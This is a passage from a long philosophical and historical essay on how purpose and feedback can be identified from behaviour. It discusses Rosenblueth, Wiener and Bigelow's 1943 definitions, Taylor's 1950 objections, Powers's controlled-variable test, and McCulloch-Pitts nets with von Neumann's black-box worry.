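Whether the lag has feedback depends on the definition. Under a common one, given in *Applications of Dynamical Systems in Engineering* (2013), two or more systems have feedback when they are connected so that each influences the other. The lag qualifies because the capacitor's voltage affects the current through the resistor, and the current changes the voltage. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature also qualifies, since the coffee's temperature affects the flow of heat and the flow of heat changes the temperature. To a good approximation, the coffee even follows the servo's equation, with a much smaller K. The definition is also hard to apply from outside because it requires two systems and the observer of a black box has only one, so someone has to decide where to divide it.

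*Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) gives a stricter definition that specifies the parts. A comparator determines the difference between a system's state and its goal, and sends an error signal that activates a controller to correct it. The servo clearly fits. A critic could argue that the lag does too, because the difference r − x is physically present as the voltage across the resistor, and that voltage drives the correcting current. The best reply is that the lag has no separate path for the error signal. In the servo, someone can cut the wire from the sensor and leave the motor working, so that the pointer runs on to the end of the scale. In the lag, the resistor both responds to the difference and carries the current, so cutting it leaves nothing to move the output. This reply separates the two devices roughly as engineers would want, but it depends on knowing how they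 are built.

The lag supports Wimsatt's complaint that philosophers had relied on intuition about feedback, a technical term that had passed into everyday vocabulary. Most people would agree that a thermostat has feedback and a cooling cup of coffee does not, but a definition that ignores how a system is built includes both.

Falk (1981) cited Wimsatt's paper in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* but still defended the view that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is. Falk also denied that evolution is a negative feedback system. Judging such cases requires a criterion that distinguishes feedback from the many other ways in which things affect one another.

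The definition in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) requires only that an object's behaviour depend on the gap between its present state and its goal. An observer can test for this by disturbing the object and watching how it responds, but a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature also passes, because its rate of cooling depends on how far it is from that temperature. Requiring that some part of the object register the gap would exclude the coffee, but the observer would then have to know how the object is built. The paper also requires purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for its output. This excludes the coffee, but not a device whose output gradually settles towards its input and is powered by an amplifier.

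### Delay and the cerebellar tremor

A real servo does not respond instantly. Its sensor, circuit and motor take time, so the motor responds to where the pointer was a moment ago. If x now stands for the distance from the target and T for the delay, the equation becomes:

x'(t) = −K x(t − T)

Suppose K is still 2 per second, the delay is one second, and someone releases the pointer after holding it one unit above the target. The motor drives it down at two units per second, so it reaches the target after half a second. But the motor is still responding to old readings, so the pointer does not stop until a second later, 1.5 units below the target. The next swing carries it about 2.1 units above. Every correction is too large because it is based on an error that has already changed.

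At the boundary between swings that die away and swings that grow, the pointer swings steadily, so one can try x = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. This satisfies the equation when ω = K and ωT = π/2, which gives KT = π/2, or about 1.57. Below that value the swings shrink, and above it they grow. For the servo with K = 2, the limit is a delay of about 0.79 seconds. Only the product KT matters, so a stronger correction can make the swings grow just as a longer delay can.

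Rosenblueth and colleagues described this failure without equations, writing that poorly damped feedback becomes positive instead of negative at certain frequencies of oscillation. In the delayed servo, each full swing at the boundary lasts four times the delay, so the motor responds a quarter of a swing late. The pointer's position lags behind the motor's speed by another quarter. The correction therefore takes effect half a swing late, when it adds to the displacement it should reduce.

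These growing swings resemble the tremor of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance of movement at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback mechanisms in purposeful movement.

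The comparison helps explain how a movement can go wrong even though the muscles are strong and the person knows where the glass should go. It also suggests why the tremor is absent at rest, when there is no goal to miss. But the resemblance is loose, because the swings in the delay equation grow with time, whereas the patient's swings grow as the glass nears the mouth. If time were responsible, a patient who carried the glass more slowly should show wider swings at the same distance from the mouth. The 1943 paper does not compare slower and faster movements.

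Growing swings do not prove that there is a feedback loop either, because an engineer could program the actuator to produce them. Changing the delay would provide stronger evidence. If a person steers a pointer while watching it on a screen, an experimenter can make the picture arrive late. A person who relies on the picture should begin to overshoot, while someone reproducing a memorised movement should not. The experimenter can do this without intervening in the person's brain, because part of the loop runs through the screen.

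### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers, an American physicist and engineer who turned to psychology in the 1950s, developed the push into a general method for finding out what a living system controls. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) began with assumptions as few as any behaviourist's. He treated the organism only as a connection between the physical quantities that affect it and those it affects, with no model of what lies between them.

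His main claim was that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, explains this with a car's cruise control. The device senses only the car's speed. It cannot detect a hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug, yet it corrects for all of them by changing the fuel supply. Someone who knows it is set to 65 miles per hour can predict how long a journey will take, but not how much fuel the car will use. To discover what such a device controls, an observer should therefore look for something that stays steady when outside events ought to have changed it.

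In Powers's test, the experimenter first guesses which quantity the system controls, then disturbs that quantity and calculates how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If the quantity varies much less than that, the system is probably stabilising it. The experimenter then checks whether the system must sense the quantity to keep it steady.

In one of Powers's experiments, a practised subject sat at a screen holding a stick pivoted near the elbow. The screen showed four short bars, or cursors, side by side. A computer moved each cursor up and down with its own slow random disturbance, which varied at no more than about 0.2 cycles per second. Moving the stick shifted all four cursors by the same amount, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the subject to choose any one cursor and hold it as steady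 as possible. The subject could not see the disturbances themselves.

One cursor stayed nearly still while the other three wandered. Powers measured the difference with a stability factor, S, which compares the variation he observed with the variation he would expect by chance. S is zero for a cursor the subject does not control and negative for one the subject steadies. He reported typical values between −4 and −9 for controlled cursors, and for uncontrolled cursors, values between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. The subject lost control of the controlled cursor when Powers covered it with a strip of cardboard, but covering the others made no difference.

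Across Powers's experiments, the correlation between the stick's position and the disturbance to the controlled cursor was normally stronger than 0.99, although the subject could not see the disturbance. The subject could see the cursor, but it hardly varied because the hand kept cancelling the disturbance, and the little variation that remained normally had a correlation below 0.1 with the stick's position. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that caused the hand to move would therefore have rejected the cursor, the one thing the subject was watching.

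Powers warned more generally that when a system controls something well, the relation between a disturbance and the system's response depends mainly on the surroundings and reveals little about the system. Under a steady push of 0.4 units per second, for example, the servo's motor ends up driving the pointer back at 0.4 units per second whatever the value of K. Only the small remaining displacement shows how strongly the servo corrects. In another experiment, Powers made the stick's effect on the cursor weaker near the centre of the screen. The subjects adjusted their movements to suit, and most noticed nothing different. Someone who recorded only disturbances and hand movements might have attributed the new pattern to the subjects.

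Such strong correction also raises the problem of delay again. Powers estimated the loop gain in a basic experiment with one cursor at −30 or stronger, meaning that a small displacement of the cursor produces a movement that would, by itself, shift the cursor at least thirty times as far in the opposite direction. If the subject made that whole movement before looking again, each error would be thirty times the last. Powers showed that a calculation in separate steps stays stable only if the output moves only a small part of the way at each step. For a gain of −30, the limit is 2/31, or about 6 per cent, and the best value is half that. He used this result to argue against psychologists who described behaviour as a chain of stimulus, response and new stimulus, because such a chain leaves out the gradual movement that keeps the loop stable.

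The test can also reveal the state a system maintains. In a one-cursor version, Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor in "some other position" than the centre. Before starting the disturbance, he recorded the position each subject chose, and the subject then kept the cursor there. He proposed the same approach for an animal that presses a lever for food. If the experimenter adds free food, the animal should press less, and the rate of free food at which it stops pressing should be the rate it had been maintaining. Powers cited earlier findings that agree with this, but they are weaker evidence than the tracking results, because almost any theory predicts that a well-fed animal will work less for food.

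The tracking results are striking, though Powers described the experiments only in general terms and gave typical results for practised subjects. To use the method, the experimenter has to know how the system's actions and the disturbance each affect the quantity; otherwise there is no expected variation to compare with the observed one. The system must also settle quickly relative to changes in the disturbance, which is why Powers kept his disturbances slow.

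More seriously, the experimenter has to think of the right quantity to test. Using the same four cursors, Powers asked subjects to hold steady some aspect of the display other than a single cursor. Some kept the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. An observer who tested each cursor separately would have concluded that these subjects controlled nothing. Powers counted sixteen static features of the display that a subject could control, one at a time. Outside the laboratory nobody can list all the candidates, so a negative result shows only that the system does not control the quantities tested.

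The disturbance must also be one that the system cannot detect directly. Suppose an engineer fits the actuator with a sensor for pushes and programs the motor to cancel each push as it arrives. The pointer would then stay steady without any feedback from its position. Powers excluded this possibility by hiding the disturbances from his subjects. An observer of an unfamiliar machine can only try many kinds of push and hope that its designer did not plan for all of them.

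The actuator fails the first part of Powers's test, while the servo and the lag pass it because each reduces the effect of a push. Covering the sensor would distinguish these two, because the servo would lose control of its pointer and the lag has no sensor to cover. But the experimenter needs to know where the sensor is and be able to reach it. A strip of cardboard is enough to block a person's view of a screen, but if a servo's sensor is sealed inside its case, the experimenter has to open the case to cover it.

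Powers held that an organism compares what it senses with an internal reference signal, which nobody outside can reach, and that "purpose" is another name for this signal. He therefore used behaviour much as Tolman had come to use it, as evidence for a purpose inside the animal, and did not equate purpose with the steadiness that his test measures. He criticised the feedback diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* because it showed the reference as an input from outside, as on a machine that someone else sets, and left out disturbances. A 1959 text from Powers's group, printed in *Living Control Systems II* (1992), states that feedback systems are always goal-seeking. This is plausible if a feedback system must have an internal reference signal, but not if anything that returns to the same state after a push counts as a feedback system.

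## The 1950 dispute over what has a purpose

Philosophers were slow to answer the 1943 paper. By 1950 Wiener's *Cybernetics* had drawn many readers to the field, and in it he recalled the paper as the programme for a large body of experimental work. Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, said he was examining the paper because of this new importance. In October 1950 *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder, one after another across 23 pages. The three men began with the wording of definitions and ended up disagreeing about whether anyone can judge purpose from an act without knowing what sort of thing performed it.

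### Taylor's objections to the definitions

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. They said he had attacked their criteria for purposeful behaviour, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation", their claim that a system may reach a final condition, and their distinction between a vague concept and a general one.

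Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that, on this definition, even a perfectly static object behaves if the things around it move. A lamp post in a busy street, for example, behaves because its distance from each passing car changes.

The lamp post example does little to weaken the classification. It shows that the definition is general, but a general term can still have a clear boundary. "Physical object" covers even more things and leaves few doubtful cases. The lamp post also supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive, and in the 1943 classification only active behaviour could count as purposeful. The problem would not have arisen if the 1943 paper had kept to its own definition of output as any change that an object *produces* in its surroundings, because the lamp post does not make the cars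 move.

"Correlation" caused more trouble, because the 1943 paper defines a goal as a final condition of definite correlation with something else. Taylor pointed out that the paper uses the word only once and never defines it. People ordinarily call two things correlated when they stand in some mutual relation, but they also use the word more strictly for a constant relation between kinds of things, as when they say that mental states are correlated with brain processes. Taylor took the paper to be using the looser sense, and thought that the stricter one would make no difference to its argument.

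The looser meaning is far too weak, because every object always stands in some spatial relation to every other object. If a driverless car runs out of petrol three metres from a tree, it has used its own energy to reach a final condition and a definite relation to the tree. The stricter meaning would have helped Rosenblueth and colleagues more than Taylor acknowledged, since homing torpedoes regularly end up at ships, while driverless cars do not regularly end up three metres from trees. But regularity is not enough either, because a clockwork toy wound up and set down on a small table will regularly end up on the floor without having that as its purpose.

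The word "final" has a similar weakness. It is the only word in the 1943 definition that excludes clocks, but every clock stops eventually. In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a 1969 Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", Rózsahegyi imagines a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. She finds it obvious that this position was not the clock's goal, since it has nothing to do with how the clock had run. An outside observer could test this by restarting the clock at different hours. If it stopped somewhere new each time, stopping at eleven was an accident. But a clock with a damaged gear might stop at eleven every time, thus reaching the same final condition from any starting point.

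Rózsahegyi reads the 1943 definition as covering only things whose internal organisation involves the final correlation. This reading excludes the damaged clock if damage does not count as part of the organisation. It also makes the definition structural, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not want.

Taylor also had a more general doubt, repeated in his rejoinder, that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He cited a 1935 paper by the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued that one can plausibly choose any actual result of a process as its end. For example, a torpedo burns fuel, warms the water, makes a noise and strikes a ship. Taylor could say that people single out the strike because they already know what navies want from torpedoes.

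The 1943 definition of teleological behaviour contains a partial answer. If someone moves the ship, the torpedo changes course and still meets it, but if someone cools the water, the torpedo does nothing to warm it back up. An observer who doesn't know what torpedoes are for could use such experiments to tell that the goal is the ship and not the warm water. The objection still holds for purposeful behaviour without feedback, which offers no such test.

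Feedback does not fully settle which things have a purpose. Taylor suggested describing negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. He offered this as equivalent to the 1943 definition, but it leaves out the goal. When a driver holds the accelerator to the floor, air resistance grows with speed until the car stops accelerating. The car's motion produces the resistance that opposes it, so Taylor's version counts this as negative feedback, although the car does not have its top speed as a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have required a margin of error between the car and a goal. But a critic could supply one by naming the top speed as the goal, because the car gains speed more slowly as it gets closer to that speed. As with the cooling cup of coffee, the behaviour does depend on a gap, but this does not explain why the point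 where the gap closes is a goal.

### A car that follows a man

Rosenblueth and Wiener answered with a new example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph. In it, a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

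Suppose someone on a hill sees the man step left and the car swerve left. The man runs behind a tree, and the car comes round the other side. The watcher concludes from these movements that the car is chasing the man, without having seen who is driving. If the watcher then finds the driver's seat empty, that doesn't change how the car moved or the danger to the man.

Rosenblueth and Wiener based their case on scientific method. They held that for the concept of purpose to be useful in science, scientists must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without studying or speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. Anyone who calls an animal's pursuit purposeful because of certain visible features should therefore say the same of a machine's pursuit with those features. Rózsahegyi reports that they also considered any appeal to human purposes irrelevant. The designer's aims do not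 determine what a servomechanism's own behaviour is directed at.

The car example is a good reply to anyone who claims to *see* purpose in a driver's pursuit and none in a machine's, but a weaker reply to Taylor. Rosenblueth and Wiener use the phrase "clear purpose" before they raise the question of who is driving, so their example assumes that the mechanical car has the purpose Taylor refused to grant it. They also move from how people detect purpose to what purpose is. A wax apple looks like a real one from across a room, and a person who can only look has no grounds for treating them differently, but nobody would define an apple by how it looks from there. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that further observation exposes the wax apple, but an observer who bites into it is studying its structure.

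The two cars may also behave alike for a few minutes and then differently. A human driver who recognises the man as an old friend may brake, while the mechanism keeps going unless its builder provided for that case. Braking is also behaviour, so this does not refute Rosenblueth and Wiener, but it limits what their example can establish. An observer who sees two systems match in one pursuit needs to see them in many other situations before concluding that they are alike in general.

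### The compass and the loaded wheel

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also dropped the requirement that purposeful behaviour be active. They gave a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples of passive purposeful behaviour.

The loaded wheel suits their method because an observer can identify it without taking it apart. On a fair wheel with 37 pockets, a given number should come up about 10 times in 370 spins, usually give or take about three. If the weight brings the number up once in every ten spins, the count will be about 37. The croupier supplies the energy, and the wheel tends towards the same pocket however hard the push. A wheel weighted with a few grams of lead counted as purposeful in 1950, although the ordinary roulette wheel had been the standard example of a machine with no purpose in 1943.

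A worn bearing that tilts a wheel slightly can give it exactly the same bias as a cheat's loading. Most people would say that only the loaded wheel serves anyone's purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could not draw this distinction, because they had ruled the cheat's intentions irrelevant and the two wheels produce the same record of results. To be consistent, they would have to call both wheels purposeful, which is the sort of result that led Taylor to say that their criteria admit too much.

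Admitting the compass also removed the definition's best protection against other unwanted cases. Only the energy requirement had excluded the cooling cup of coffee and the passive lag. If a compass needle can have a purpose because it swings back to north, the coffee and the lag must be excluded for some other reason. The obvious reason is that neither has a part that senses the gap from its final state and corrects it, but this describes their internal structure rather than their behaviour.

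### Taylor's rejoinder

Taylor called the reply penetrating and admirably lucid, and agreed that it removed some of the difficulties, but he thought fundamental questions remained. Rosenblueth and Wiener had rebuked him for criticising their idea of purpose without offering one of his own. He accepted the rebuke but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He was right, since one can show that a definition includes damaged clocks without having a better one.

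He then offered a definition adapted from a 1926 analysis by the philosopher C. J. Ducasse. An agent acts purposively when it desires some future thing, believes that a course of action will bring it about, and acts accordingly. This excludes the stopped clock, the compass and both roulette wheels, because none of them desires or believes anything. It also separates the two cars, because the human driver wants to hit the man and believes that steering left will do it, while the mechanism has no desires or beliefs unless someone can show otherwise.

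People often act on purpose without conscious thought, so Taylor used "belief" and "desire" broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor said that similar remarks apply to desire.

This makes the definition fit human action much better, but it also makes machines harder to exclude. The evidence that the man had a belief about the chair is that he sat down on it. If sitting down without a thought can express a belief, then perhaps turning towards a noise can too, and a torpedo "believes" in this thin sense that the ship lies to port. To deny that the torpedo has a belief, Taylor has to say what the man has that the torpedo lacks. He cannot point to conscious thought about the chair, because the man had none. He could point to the man's other conscious thoughts, or to his having a mind, but that means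 judging the act by the nature of the actor, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had refused to do. Taylor's definition therefore clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it.

Taylor's remark about self-knowledge is a stronger objection to the behavioural view. He allowed that people may have to infer one another's purposes from what they do, but an agent need not observe its own behaviour to learn its purpose. A woman who gets into her car to visit her sister knows where she is going before she turns the key. If the battery is flat and the car won't start, she still had that purpose, although there was no pursuit for anyone to analyse.

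A defender of the behavioural view could reply that people know some public facts about themselves without looking. Someone sitting at a table can tell with closed eyes that his legs are crossed, and anyone who bends down can see it. The woman might likewise have a special means of knowing a fact that outsiders can learn by watching her. This shows that private access to a fact does not make the fact private. But others can see the crossed legs while their owner feels them, whereas the woman's journey never took place. The defender then has to say that her purpose consists in what she *would* have done with a working battery. This account is still behavioural, though much of the behaviour is hypothetical, and something in her present condition presumably makes the hypothetical statements true.

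Rosenblueth and colleagues were in a weak position to dismiss Taylor's point. In 1943 they had argued that purpose is real because we are aware of voluntary activity, and Taylor was appealing to much the same awareness. If that awareness is good evidence that purposes exist, they needed to explain why it is no evidence of what a purpose is.

Taylor also questioned whether the idea was new and whether it needed the word "purpose". He found a virtually identical thesis in Ralph Barton Perry's 1917 paper, which also discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Three years before Perry, Stevenson Smith had collected many examples of what Rosenblueth and Wiener now called teleological behaviour, but he described them simply as auto-adjustment and never connected them with purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener could repeat their claim that the concept is useful, but they would then have to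 show that it lets an investigator find out or predict something Smith could not, and it is hard to think of anything like that for a thermostat.

### Objects that are absent and goals that coincide

In 1959 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems for the 1943 definition, the missing goal object and multiple goals. Both depend on what a goal is, which the founding paper left unclear. It defined a goal as a final condition, yet it also described "signals from the goal" that guide behaviour on the way. In a 1963 book, as Rózsahegyi reports, Scheffler pointed out that the same thing cannot be both the final condition and the source of the signals. The final condition comes after the behaviour, so it cannot send signals that guide it. Whatever sends the signals must exist all along, and must therefore be the object that the machine is trying to reach.

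According to Rózsahegyi, Rosenblueth and Wiener's own examples fit this reading. They took the goal of a sound-seeking torpedo to be the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine to be the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog to be the rabbit it chases.

A light-seeking machine in a completely dark room rolls about, turning its photocell from side to side. A person would naturally describe it as looking for a light. By the 1943 definition, however, its behaviour is not teleological, because the room contains no light for it to reach and no signals arrive to guide it. A second machine with the same motors but a dead photocell would roll and turn in the same way, so an observer could not tell from a record of their movements in the dark which machine was looking for a light.

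Rosenblueth and Wiener could tell the observer to switch on a lamp. One machine will turn towards it and the other will not, so the difference does appear in behaviour, provided that the observer may count what a machine would do in other conditions. This is a reasonable answer for the light-seeking machine, but it does not cover every search. Before anyone had proved that no fraction equals the square root of two, someone might have spent years looking for one. No experimenter could have put that fraction in front of the searcher to see what happened. Perry's hunt for a missing pin raised a milder form of the same difficulty. Taylor's definition easily covers both cases, because a person can want something that does not exist and believe that it does.

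Multiple goals cause trouble even when the object is present. A torpedo that steers by sound towards a ship also runs towards the ship's propeller, the loudest noise in the area, and a large mass of steel. It gets closer to all of these at once, so its behaviour satisfies the definition for each of them. Rosenblueth and Wiener answer that the goal is the source of the sound, but they need a reason for preferring the sound to the steel.

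An experimenter can find such a reason by separating things that usually go together. If a boat tows a noisemaker well behind a silent ship and the torpedo goes for the noisemaker, it was not following the ship's steel. Decoys are also awkward for the behavioural view, because on Rosenblueth and Wiener's account a torpedo that destroys one has reached its goal, while the crew who fired it will say that it missed. Rosenblueth and Wiener can reply that the crew's goal differs from the torpedo's, and they are committed to saying so because they refuse to consult the designer.

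The experiment can test only those candidate goals that someone has thought of and can separate from one another. A propeller's noise contains many pitches, and the torpedo may be steering by one of them or by their combined loudness. Powers later had the same difficulty when he tested which features of a display his subjects controlled. As with the dark room, the behavioural definition holds if unlimited further experiments are allowed, but no finite record is guaranteed to identify a single goal.

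Rózsahegyi argued that a goal is a relation between machine and object, not the object itself. She took up an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, a machine that may either seek light or avoid it. The same lamp sends the same signals in both cases, yet one machine ends up beside it and the other in the far corner, so the lamp alone cannot be the goal. In her view, the machine's internal structure determines what the signals mean to it. This corrects the 1943 paper's confusion of object and condition, and returns its definition to the final relation with which it began.

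She then asked how a relation that does not yet exist can guide the machine. She answered that the machine's structure already contains the relation as a possibility, and that this structure comes from a human designer who had the end in mind. She concluded that an automaton's goals make sense only as part of human activity. This goes too far. The torpedo got its structure from a designer, but a torpedo that came together by accident, with the same parts in the same places, would pursue ships just as well.

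Rózsahegyi granted that human purposes are not enough to account for a machine's purpose, since a torpedo and a hunting rifle both serve human ends. The rifle fires in the same way whether it points at a deer or at the sky, while the appearance of a target changes how the torpedo behaves. For her this difference justifies talk of an "inner" purpose, as long as one remembers that the term leaves out the people around the machine. Nahas takes a stricter view, closer to Taylor's, and holds that the purposes of artefacts always presuppose an agent who has goals. On this view, a torpedo that came about by accident would steer towards ships but have no goal.

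### Churchman and Ackoff on choosing among means

In 1950, the American philosophers C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff proposed an alternative. They distinguished classes of things that share a structure from classes of things that share a product, and they tied purpose to a choice among means. Churchman's *On Inquiring Systems* (1962) presents a later version of the scheme, based on the work of the philosopher Edgar Singer and explained with the example of an electric stove.

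The stove has four knobs that control four burners. Knobs in the same position belong to one "morphological" class, and so do burners whose temperatures are within five degrees Fahrenheit of each other. These classes depend only on what state things are in. When someone turns a knob, a burner heats up and a pot of water boils. Several positions of the knob would have boiled the water, and together they form a "functional" class, whose members differ in form but have a common product. This almost reverses the 1943 paper's use of "functional". Now suppose a cook can turn any knob to any position. Churchman calls the cook a purposive individual, the boiling water the cook's purpose, and the set of things the cook can produce a "teleological" class.

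"Produce" here has Singer's strict meaning, in which an earlier event produces a later one only if the later one could not have happened without it. Read literally, this would leave the functional class empty, because no single knob position is necessary if several would boil the water. Churchman explains that Singer relaxed the condition by calling a kind of thing a *potential* producer if some things of that kind have yielded the product in a given type of environment, even though others have not. One can then speak of the probability that a thing of that kind will yield the product.

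The members of a teleological class must also have an order of effectiveness, which depends on these probabilities and on the values of whoever chooses. Churchman suggests multiplying the weight of each end by the probability of achieving it. Suppose a cook wants boiling water soon and also wants to save electricity. The high setting gives a 0.95 chance of the first and a 0.1 chance of the second, and the medium setting gives 0.6 and 0.8. A hurried cook who gives the boiling water a weight of 3 and the saving a weight of 1 gets 2.95 for high and 2.6 for medium, and so should choose high. A cook with the same stove who gives each end a weight of 1 gets 1.05 for high and 1.4 for medium, and so should choose medium.

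This scheme deals well with Taylor's complaint that the 1943 criteria admit too much. It excludes the lamp post, the stopped clock, the compass and the loaded wheel because they select nothing from a range of alternatives. The gun, which was hard to place in 1943, becomes a means in the same class as knives and poison, and the purposive individual is the person who picks it. The scheme also helps with multiple goals, since an observer can offer a choice between one thing that serves only the first candidate goal and another that serves only the second. It does not help with the man who looked for a fraction equal to the square root of two, because nothing he could do could have produced one.

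It is less clear whether a torpedo chooses. It can turn left or right, and in different circumstances either turn leads to the ship, so on a generous reading it has alternative means to a common end. But given the same signals it always makes the same turn. If a purposive individual must be able to act in more than one way in the *same* circumstances, the torpedo does not qualify. The cook might not qualify either, if the state of the cook's brain determines which knob to turn. To include the cook, the definition has to fix only the outward circumstances and let the inner state vary, but then some quite simple machines also qualify. A thermostat could have a gas heater and an electric one, with a coin toss determining which it turns on. It would then have alternatives, but no order of effectiveness among them. If its builder replaces the coin with a list of fuel prices and a rule to use the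 cheaper heater, the thermostat also has such an order, which depends on one of its own properties.

Churchman and Ackoff's definition includes the thermostat that responds to prices, and some people will take this as proof that the definition is still too wide. Churchman and Ackoff could reasonably answer that this thermostat differs from an ordinary one in a way that matters, and that the difference is one of degree all the way up to the cook. An observer can detect this difference without opening the case, by changing the prices and seeing whether the thermostat switches heaters. Watching alone would not be enough, because an observer who watches a cook boil one pot of water sees only one knob in one position, and the definition concerns the positions that the cook passed over. To learn about those, the observer has to disconnect the burner and see whether the cook moves the pot to another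 one.

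## What can be learned about a closed box

In the dispute of 1950, the behavioural view often survived because an observer could always try another experiment, such as moving the ship or lighting a lamp. Between 1943 and 1961, Wiener, his colleagues and a few of their readers worked out how much such experiments can reveal. They considered, in effect, an observer who could run any number of experiments but could not open the machine.

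### Many nets, one behaviour

In 1943 McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They designed only internal structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had left out of their classification that year. Their formal neuron is a much simplified nerve cell that either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. It fires if enough of the neurons that excite it fired one tick earlier and no neuron that inhibits it did.

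A neuron that needs two exciting signals computes "and", because both of the neurons leading to it must fire. If it needs only one, it computes "or". An inhibiting connection supplies "not". Kay explains in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, a history of McCulloch's work, that different arrangements of such neurons could yield the same outcome, and that logical formulas could describe all of these equivalent nets.

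"A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" describes a net that reproduces a sensory illusion in which a cold object touched to the skin for only a moment can feel hot. In this net, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor fired one tick earlier. It also fires if the cold receptor fired three ticks earlier but not two ticks earlier. Someone who knew only that the heat neuron had fired could not tell which of these had happened.

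McCulloch and Pitts argued that a net with fixed connections can do the same work as one that learns by changing its connections, provided it contains loops. A signal can circulate around a loop indefinitely and so preserve a trace of a past event. This matters for Perry's view that acting for the sake of an outcome requires learning, because an observer can see that an animal's earlier failures affect what it does now, but not whether its connections have changed or a signal is still circulating.

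McCulloch and Pitts told psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary." A doctor who knows how a patient's neurons are connected and which are firing can predict what follows without knowing the patient's past. The doctor can't work out the past in the same way, because an "or" neuron may have fired for either of two reasons. No doctor in 1943 could see which neurons were firing, so the patient's history remained useful in practice.

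In the 1930s Alan Turing described an abstract computer with an unlimited tape, now called a Turing machine. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that their nets could match it if given a tape and the means to read and move it. A finite net without a tape has only finitely many states, so it cannot, for example, check whether two messages of unlimited length are the same. Piccinini (2004) calls it a misconception that McCulloch and Pitts showed that their nets could compute whatever Turing machines can. But an observer only ever sees a finite amount of behaviour, and some net can reproduce any finite table of inputs and outputs.

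### Von Neumann's letter to Wiener

John von Neumann admired these nets and had used them as a model in designing the memory of an early electronic computer. On 29 November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that the "devastatingly general" results of Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had left the study of the brain worse off than before. If a suitable net can produce any definite behaviour, then we learn only that an organism contains a suitable mechanism when we observe it behaving in some definite way, and nobody doubted that. To find out which mechanism it contains, someone has to examine the cells.

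This is a serious problem for anyone who uses behaviour as evidence of a goal inside an animal, as Tolman did. Macfarlane's rats learned to swim to their food and then found it by wading, but many different nets would produce the same performance. Some might contain a part that registers where the food is. In others, knowledge of the food's position might be spread over so many neurons that no single part holds it.

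Von Neumann's argument is compatible with learning a mechanism's minimum size from its behaviour. Someone who can memorise any one of 1,000 code words, wait a minute and repeat it must be able to be in at least 1,000 different states during that minute. Nine on-off neurons could not hold the word by themselves, because they have only 512 possible patterns of firing. Ten have 1,024, which would be enough. Behaviour cannot set a maximum size, because a larger mechanism can always produce the same behaviour as a smaller one.

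Behaviour can also rule out particular designs. Kay describes a 1945 paper in which McCulloch constructed a net that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An observer who saw an animal choose this way could conclude that it does not give each option a fixed score and take the highest, because no scores fit all three choices. The observer would have to be sure that one choice had not changed the animal before the next. Churchman and Ackoff's definition of purpose would also be hard to apply to such an animal, since it requires an order among the means the animal chooses from.

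Von Neumann did not think that the neurology of his day could supply the missing details. Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, quotes him comparing it to trying to understand the room-sized computer ENIAC with no tool "more delicate than playing with a fire hose". He also did not expect a simpler animal such as an ant to help much. An ant has fewer neurons, but its body chemistry is harder to study, its typical disorders are less well known, and it can communicate much less to an experimenter than a person can.

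Von Neumann therefore proposed starting with viruses and finding the position of every part, as in a detailed drawing of a machine. He guessed that a locomotive has tens of thousands of parts, and by that comparison the task did not seem hopeless. He chose viruses partly because he believed that they could find their way about, move towards food and use it, but a virus drifts until it bumps into a cell. He had attributed a goal to something too small for anyone to observe properly, and better observation from outside would have corrected him as well as a list of its parts.

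In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 talk, von Neumann treated each element of an automaton as a black box, assuming that it had definite outward characteristics, and asked what a large number of such elements could do together. Lamm contrasts this with the 1943 paper about purpose, which treats the whole system as a black box. Lamm also reports that, in the discussion after the talk, McCulloch said his own results had not explained how the nervous system achieves any particular result.

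### Science as the opening of boxes

Rosenblueth and Wiener had already explained how an investigator gets from the outside of a system to the inside in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945). Shalizi describes the paper in *Opening a Closed Box* as one of the first self-conscious statements of how and why scientists use models. Podnieks (2018) writes in *Philosophy of Modeling* that philosophers paid it little attention.

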